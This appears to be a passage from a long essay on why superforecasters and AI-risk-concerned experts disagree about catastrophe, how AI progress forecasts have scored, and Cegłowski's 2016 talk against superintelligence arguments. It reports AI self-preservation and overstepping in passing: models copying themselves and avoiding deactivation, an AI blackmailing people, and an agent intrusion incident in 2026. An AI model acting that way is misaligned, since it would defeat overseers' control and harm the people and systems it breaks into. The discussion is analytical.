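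The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The best crux on this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both pseudonyms).

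| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move, while a no would bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's chances of a yes into one figure, 22.17%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A simple weighted average of the two outcomes then gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. On the logarithmic scale used for the scores, disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48.

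### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

Despite the 5% figure, evidence could change the sceptics' minds. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, if METR found the three abilities, but the sceptics gave that a median chance of only 1%. They also couldn't have expected to change their minds that much without being inconsistent. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

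A quiet few years before 2030 would only mildly reassure the concerned group, because the question runs to 2100. There may also have been better cruxes that nobody thought of. But if two people disagree this much, any single question likely to bring them together would probably have done so already.

The two sides also interpreted the same event differently. Ume, a concerned participant, would have lowered a forecast of 60% to 3% if METR had found the three abilities. Ume reasoned that a hostile system with those abilities would be clever enough to hide them, so a system that displayed them was probably friendly. Several others in the group would have become more worried.

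The medians for some other questions show how little the two sides' uncertainties overlapped. Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not combine exactly.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
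| AI, unasked, writes and releases AI software that is better at writing AI software | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

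The questions about computing and about AI software come closest to premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++, because both concern whether AI has begun to improve itself. The sceptics thought both developments very unlikely by 2030. But they gave better odds than the concerned group did that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem, so they did not have a low opinion of AI's prospects in general. By the participants' own figures, whether AI solves the problem should scarcely change anyone's mind about catastrophe.

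The METR question runs until 31 December 2030. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 resembles parts of what it describes, but the question resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes that models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation of them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that "avoid deactivation" could mean renting space for spare copies from several cloud companies, or the much harder task of breaking into secure computing centres. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether the event had happened.

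These conditional forecasts are also fragile. FRI asked twice whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned participants' median risk of catastrophe, given a yes, was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Because each side had only 11 people, chance largely determined the ranking of most of the sceptics' cruxes. The METR question has better support than most, since it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

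### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two sides agreed more about whether AI would become powerful than about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group's median was 88%. In Chalmers's terms, the sceptics roughly accepted premise 1, but they disagreed with the concerned group about what happens "soon after". The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group also gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%.

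Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Others thought that robots would lag behind software, that useful training data would run out, or that society would decide against using powerful AI widely. The median probability given to this last possibility was 20.4% among the sceptics and 4% among the concerned. Each of these is a reason to expect a slow takeoff, or none before 2100, without thinking that superhuman machines are impossible.

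Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, whether caused by AI acting on its own or by people misusing it. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 in a typical country.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
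| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the total risk over 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made this its headline idea. The result fits the sceptics' protests that they were worried too. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

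But the two sides agreed partly because the question covered such a wide range of outcomes. Both a surveillance state that makes people miserable and a machine that kills everyone would count, and the two sides may have had different outcomes in mind. When FRI asked only about AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the median was 12% for the concerned group and about 0.02% for the sceptics. Timing explains much of the disagreement, but the sceptics also doubted that AI systems would have goals that led them to kill people, or that killing everyone would be feasible.

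### Which outcome needs the long chain of events

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about matters more basic than AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. They thought a long series of things would have to go wrong before AI could kill everyone, which made that outcome improbable. The concerned group started from what more intelligent species have done to others. The arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, so this group expected people to fare badly once machines are far more capable than they are.

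A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". In an invented example, if extinction requires four things to go wrong, and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.8%. If survival requires three things to go right, and each has a 70% chance, the risk is 66%. Both calculations are valid, and both rely on the principle that long chains are improbable. That principle supports the sceptics only if survival is the default, which is the point in dispute. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary for AI to wipe out humanity or for humanity to go on living alongside something much cleverer.

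Each side also trusted its own kind of people. Among the questions about 2030, the sceptics' most valuable crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from a change of mind among the alignment researchers, while the concerned group would have learned a little from one among the superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was simple conformity, because if people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would persuade you too. But relying on each other in this way makes opinion within a group slow to shift, since members may all be waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

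Readers of the study disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance shows. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned side has to argue in steps, because anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why it will come, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that this was probably the explanation but didn't help, since the aim is to be right, not to argue a hard case well. The second commenter argued that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it is not an exception.

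Another reply was that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about world politics that resolve within months, and that several of the concerned participants had equally good records. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, questions were open for an average of 214 days. Nobody has shown that skill at such questions carries over to forecasts about the end of the century. The sceptics' resistance is also less surprising because FRI had picked people whose estimates were still below 1% after the tournament. Their resistance is some evidence that the argument for catastrophe by 2100 is weaker than its supporters think, but it is hardly an extremely strong sign, and it bears less on a takeoff that comes later or leaves people alive.

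## How sceptics' and insiders' forecasts of AI progress have scored

The superforecasters' doubts about AI would be more credible if their skill at forecasting world politics extended to AI. Some of the tournament's short-run questions have now resolved, so the forecasts can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Four were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests, and AI did better on all four than either group expected.

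| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

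The tournament's domain experts, specialists answering questions in their own field, also thought each of these outcomes less likely than not, but they gave them two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI, but this assumes that the four results were independent. The same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 is easier to defend.

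Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better score on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about the technology they work on.

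Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. So the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly is good for most questions, but it fails when the thing being forecast is already changing fast.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, scored a later and wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only a little, because someone who stretched their six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well. But an event that takes 18 months instead of six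 takes three times as long as predicted, so "a little" understates the error.

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI set it up because there was little systematic work on what these groups believe about AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

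| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030; most others were lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
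| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027 scenario: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they scale up a company's current rate of sales to a full year.

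The largest misses were in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

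Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of AI progress were too slow, and they probably apply to other forecasters. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress on a test is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quite suddenly.

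Todd chose which forecasts to score after seeing the results, and has a stake in the outcome. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused it of repeating company hype. The finding that almost everyone was too cautious helps rebut that criticism. However, Todd also reports forecasts that failed, and one that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026.

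The Forecasting Research Institute's own results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, agree with Todd's. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI had already solved. The experts still expected a score of 33% years too late, but a jump in the score can exaggerate the change in ability.

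### A check on questions set in advance

In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the organisers fixed the questions before the year's results came in, which avoids the problem of choosing them afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the answers of 421 people. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid change. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

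The forecasters' median predictions for tests of AI ability were mostly close. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their predictions were somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix faults in real software (88% predicted, 81% actual), and much too low for a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

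Todd's "almost everyone" is too broad for benchmarks. These forecasters predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, while Todd, answering in August 2025, expected a lower score than that even at the end of 2026. But even people who expected a transformation within a few years badly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on near-term forecasts as those who expected them later, which gives little support for using near-term accuracy to settle the larger dispute. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

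### How the AI 2027 scenario has done

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over programming and then going on to superintelligence within a single year. It is one of the most detailed insider forecasts of a fast takeoff, and it contains many checkable figures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace they described. They later raised this to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised it again, to between 70% and 90%.

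This is a good score for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its accuracy varied a lot between predictions, though. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The regrading found that the scenario was most wrong about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, and that the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as predicted.

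The most important measure for the takeoff argument is how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies' own researchers, and this speedup was smaller than the scenario predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. No one has yet been able to grade the takeoff itself, which the scenario places in 2027. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But that calculation assumes that the scenario is wrong only about the speed of events, and the results so far can't show that.

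### What cautious forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has not had one. Todd also wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Public attention has been slow to change too. Epoch AI's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

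Some confident predictions of rapid progress also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* describes a programmer who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own system would match him at proving theorems by the end of 2025, but it did not. Marcus, who had dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

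An insider's review of earlier forecasts shows that caution was justified about practical tasks, but less so about mathematics. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra reviewed ten predictions made that January. Each pair of predictions had one task that Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. AI had achieved a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and had arguably done research fit for a leading mathematics journal, which was one of the harder tasks. But nobody had clearly shown an AI system organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding was well out of reach. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics far ahead and practical arrangements roughly on schedule.

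Results from inside companies suggest a similar gap. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with hours on METR's test. Forecasters whose predictions were too low on METR's measure may have been less wrong about how useful AI would be in practice.

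### From a track record to credibility

The scores are a reason to trust the superforecasters of 2022 less on how fast AI improves at testable tasks, but a weaker reason to distrust superforecasters now, because they have changed their minds. In a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected progress slightly sooner than experts did. The median superforecaster thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

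All three groups may still have underestimated the pace of progress. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and they predicted it would reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one of 3 hours 6 minutes.

In the same survey, the median date for human-level AI, if it comes before 2100, was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. These dates are harder to interpret because LEAP asked when most of its own panellists would agree that such AI exists. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argues that respondents probably misread another LEAP question and recommends separating beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel.

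It is also uncertain how long a good or bad forecasting record lasts. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, which asked about the same 32 milestones. The 2016 group did very well, with six of their median dates too early and six too late. The 2022 group did very badly, with nine milestones arriving sooner than they expected and none later. ChatGPT reached five of those nine within about three months, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

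The surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date in the second was three years later than in the first. Alexander suspects that people answer such questions partly by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about six years", whatever the current date. If so, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, and anyone who trusted the researchers in the second survey because of that record would have been badly misled.

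The direction of the error can also change. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a July 2021 analysis of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster AI progress than occurred. Some errors are due to general overconfidence. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. According to his *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (2025), their ranges on one question about programming contests were so narrow that at most half could be right, whatever happened.

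Being wrong about speed also has a limited effect on the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe. In FRI's second study, the median sceptic already gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. If someone raised this to 100% because of the scores but kept the rest of the sceptic's reasoning, a risk of 0.12% would become about 0.13%. An earlier arrival could raise it further, by leaving more years before 2100 for something to go wrong and less time to prepare. But none of the resolved questions test the sceptics' other doubts, about AI's goals and the feasibility of killing everyone.

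The scores bear a little more on premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++. Progress would probably be rapid if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but also if companies had spent far more on computing power and staff, so rapid progress alone has a likelihood ratio not far above one. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring how much AI itself is contributing, which METR has tried to do at Anthropic. Cotra thinks an intelligence explosion could begin very soon, but she declined to raise her probability of extreme outcomes automatically when the milestones came early, partly because tasks that are easy to specify in a forecast are also unusually easy for AI.

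FRI found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. If accurate forecasters had been consistently more worried than inaccurate ones, that would have been evidence for the worry. The result is not strong evidence that no connection exists, because the accuracy scores combined AI with nuclear weapons, hydrogen and other subjects, and a forecaster could be good at one and bad at another. But it does mean that nobody can yet identify the right estimate of extinction risk by asking the tournament's best forecasters.

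The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the domain experts at 9%. Others are about employment in rich countries and the share of the American economy from software and information services. These will test the cautious forecasters on the economic effects of AI, where their record so far is good.

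## Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk: when to resist an argument one cannot refute

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies distrusted long arguments about AI, including ones they could restate accurately. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, had defended a similar attitude years earlier in "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk he gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He was responding to the book *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom argues that an intelligence explosion is a serious danger. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk almost ten years later.

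Cegłowski thought Bostrom's argument was weak and gave eleven objections to it. To protect listeners who found it convincing, he separately argued that they should distrust it because of who believes it and how the belief affects those people.

### Objections to the premises

Cegłowski begins with the premises he thinks Bostrom needs:

1. Minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so people could in principle copy it.
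3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, some perhaps far more intelligent than ours.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski readily accepts that the brain is ordinary matter, and he sees no reason to think human intelligence is near the natural limit. So he largely accepts that superhuman machines are possible. Most of his objections are about how fast machines would improve and how much harm they could do.

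In January 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017). Gray praises Cegłowski for setting out Bostrom's case well but corrects the last premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would help with many goals, not that every intelligent system will want it.

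Cegłowski doubts that an AI could improve itself repeatedly. He argues that a surgeon can't become a better surgeon by operating on the relevant part of their own brain, because brains are too interconnected, and that AI systems may be too. Gray answers that, unlike a surgeon, a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart, or build a successor from a copy of its code. Gray also expected AI systems to take over some of the work of designing AI. This has begun, though not yet on the scale that an intelligence explosion would need.

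Another objection is that intelligent creatures need a long childhood. An AI would have to learn from the world and from people, which happens at human speed. Gray replies that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, and estimates that Britain's health service provides that many every 3.6 hours. A machine trained on a year of its records would therefore have about 50,000 years of experience. This is a good answer for anything people have already recorded, but a weaker one for new knowledge, since finding out whether a new drug works over five years may still take five years.

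Cegłowski also argues that ability belongs to civilisations more than to individuals. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would take centuries before anyone there could make a microchip. Gray answers that a computer can run many copies of a capable mind, all sharing what they learn and starting with humanity's accumulated knowledge. Those copies would overcome the limits of a lone genius, but they would still need a chip factory to make chips.

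Gray ends the reply by listing five beliefs that, if false, would make Cegłowski's view much more attractive. One is that self-improvement can become a feedback loop that doubles ability in something closer to weeks than years. Gray gives reasons to think such a loop is possible but hardly any to expect that speed, on which premise 3 of the takeoff argument (the step from AI+ to AI++) most depends.

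Cegłowski argues that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee success. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and an AI on a server would also have to get its way by talking. Even with machine guns, Australian soldiers failed to wipe out the local emus in the 1930s. Gray replies that a program with an internet connection can trade shares, hire people or blackmail them, and that people are easier to persuade than cats. Gray adds that the cleverer side improves its methods over many encounters, as people did when they went from clubbing rats to poisoning them. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems supports Gray on one point, that a program without a body can do harm far from its own server.

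Cegłowski thinks that complex minds will have complex motives and that an intelligent machine might not be ambitious. He gives the example of his cleverest room-mate, who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Gray replies that a company can be complicated and still have the simple goal of making money. Gray also points out that developers can earn more from a system that solves many problems than from one that plays games all day. So a single-minded machine is possible, but whether people will build one depends on their methods and on what customers want.

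One of Cegłowski's eleven objections works against him. He says that people "can't even build a secure webcam", so they won't program a perfect set of values into a machine at the first attempt. If he is right, that makes AI more dangerous. Gray agrees that nobody should rely on getting everything right first time, and recommends designing systems that have limited tasks and can tolerate mistakes.

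### The case from the believers

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine being completely convinced, after an hour's conversation, by visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. He thinks the audience should still turn the visitors away, because they live in a remote compound, speak in unison and resemble a cult in every other respect.

Cegłowski also compares belief in superintelligence to religion. He says believers expect an all-powerful being, feel they must act at once, and ask for money. He counts four ways they hope to escape death: medical nanotechnology, scanning the brain into a computer, rebuilding the dead from other people's memories, and, if this world is a simulation, restoring a backup. These hopes are his best evidence of wishful thinking, because most people would like to live longer. But wishful thinking explains hopes about AI better than fears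 that it will kill people.

Much of this part of the talk is about the effects of believing in a takeoff. To people who think trillions of future lives depend on AI, poverty and malaria seem unimportant. Rich technologists start to see themselves as heroes, and some begin to behave like the scheming machines they imagine. All of this could be true without making a takeoff any less likely. As Gray says, nobody should base the nuclear security budget on whether they like the temperament of Leó Szilárd, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb. The effects matter when deciding how much attention to give the idea. But Cegłowski offered little evidence for his fear that it was distracting the industry from surveillance and other harms of existing AI, and Gray offered little for the expectation that concern about one danger would increase concern about the others.

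Gray's main reply to the UFO story is that "argument screens off evidence from authority". Odd people may tend to have bad arguments, which is a reason to be wary of them before they speak. But once you have heard an argument and judged it for yourself, the speaker's oddness is no further evidence against it.

This is true only of the parts of an argument that the listener can check. A listener who sometimes misses flaws can still learn something from the robes, because a cult's arguments may contain more of the flaws that the listener would miss. After an hour of good answers, the robes should count for less, but they should still count for something. Gray accepts that appearances are useful up to a point, but says they are good in this case and names ten respected researchers. Two of them, Horvitz and Selman, had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

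Gray also objects that using the outside view means rejecting every exceptional success in advance. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who doubted the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong. If Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, he would have had almost no precedent to cite. People who use the outside view would indeed miss these exceptions, but they would be right to reject nearly everyone else who makes such a prediction. Gray answers that missing every exception becomes a fatal mistake when experiments could do too much harm. This is a good reason to take precautions against an unlikely disaster, but it does not make the disaster more likely.

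### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

Philosophers have a respectable way to reject an argument without first finding its flaw. The British philosopher G. E. Moore used it against sceptics who argued that nobody can know whether anything exists outside the mind. He gestured with each hand, said "Here is one hand, and here is another", and concluded that human hands exist. He was surer of his hands than of any premise in the sceptics' argument, so he inferred that one of their premises was false. The philosopher William Lycan complains that critics have hardly considered this reply, let alone rebutted it.

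Philosophers use the same move in ethics. *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments* examines its use against moral error theory, which implies that nothing is morally wrong. The reply is that some things are morally wrong, so the theory is false.

The move has a basis in probability, because a conclusion can't be less probable than the combination of premises that implies it. Suppose an argument has five independent premises and someone gives each an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 33%, so they can't consistently give the conclusion 1%. To be consistent, they could either keep the 1% and lower every premise to about 40%, or raise the conclusion to at least 33%. Moore acknowledged that his opponents could reason from their principles to the denial of his knowledge as validly as he reasoned in the other direction.

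The choice depends on which claim the person has better reason to believe. Moore said that one must know a proof's premise, not merely believe it. He knew that he had hands, but nobody knows in this way that machines won't far surpass people within a few decades. A sceptic can still reason as Moore did, but their conclusion will be only as secure as their grounds for thinking a takeoff unlikely.

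### Arguments that convince whether or not they are true

Cegłowski took part of his case from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay that Scott Alexander first published in January 2013. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around imaginary cosmic disasters, and found him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks were almost as persuasive, but they contradicted one another, since Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

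If false arguments in some field seem just as convincing to you as true ones, then being convinced has a likelihood ratio of one and gives you no reason to change your opinion. Cegłowski had evidence of this about himself. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and he sometimes pulled over under a street light, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. This gives him good reason to distrust his own sense of conviction, but someone with a better record has less reason to distrust theirs.

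Alexander's policy, unlike Moore's, doesn't require any confidence that the conclusion is false, so it doesn't favour sceptics. A reader who can't judge Bostrom's argument probably can't judge Cegłowski's eleven objections either, and under the policy should return to whatever they thought before hearing both. Alexander could defer to a consensus of professors on ancient history, but experts on AI disagree about a takeoff.

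Alexander also limits the policy to notoriously deceptive subjects that a person knows little about. He thinks people who never learn such caution are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. Alexander takes AI risk seriously, so he does not draw Cegłowski's conclusion from his own idea.

### Absurdity as a guide to the future

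For many people, the resistance comes from a sense that a takeoff is absurd. Even *Absurdity heuristic*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many people believe in AI risk, calls this sense normally very useful for detecting nonsense. Yudkowsky thinks it fails for the distant future. He recalls, in a passage that Alexander quotes in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, that the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud in 1913, partly for saying that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. Everyday life can change beyond recognition in fifty years, even though physical laws stay the same. Yudkowsky concludes that people who dismissed predictions as absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know".

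That conclusion is probably too strong. Yudkowsky's evidence is an absurd-sounding prediction that came true, and a fair test would also include those that didn't. Suppose we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, a common method that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance scores worse than someone who gives each a 50% chance only if more than about 15% come true. Yudkowsky offers no count, and 15% seems high. The explanation is more convincing than the statistic, because surface absurdity should count for less against a prediction about 2070 than against one about next week.

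Cegłowski thinks people today understand the mind about as well as seventeenth-century alchemists understood matter. The alchemists wanted to turn base metals into gold, and he notes that physicists can now do it, though the gold is radioactive. The same physics made the atomic bomb possible. An onlooker who called transmutation absurd would have been right to expect nothing from the alchemists, but wrong to think it impossible and unprepared for the danger.

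Alexander defends limited use of absurdity as a reason to reject a claim. His example is Neom, a Saudi plan that includes a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. One could calculate that it would cost ten times its budget, but this assumes that the Saudis can't build for a tenth of what everyone else pays. One could check their past projects, but this assumes that they have no secret construction technology. Everyone who makes an argument eventually stops at a possibility they find too absurd to investigate, so Alexander recommends practice in making predictions. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas too early.

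### Disbelief one expects to lose

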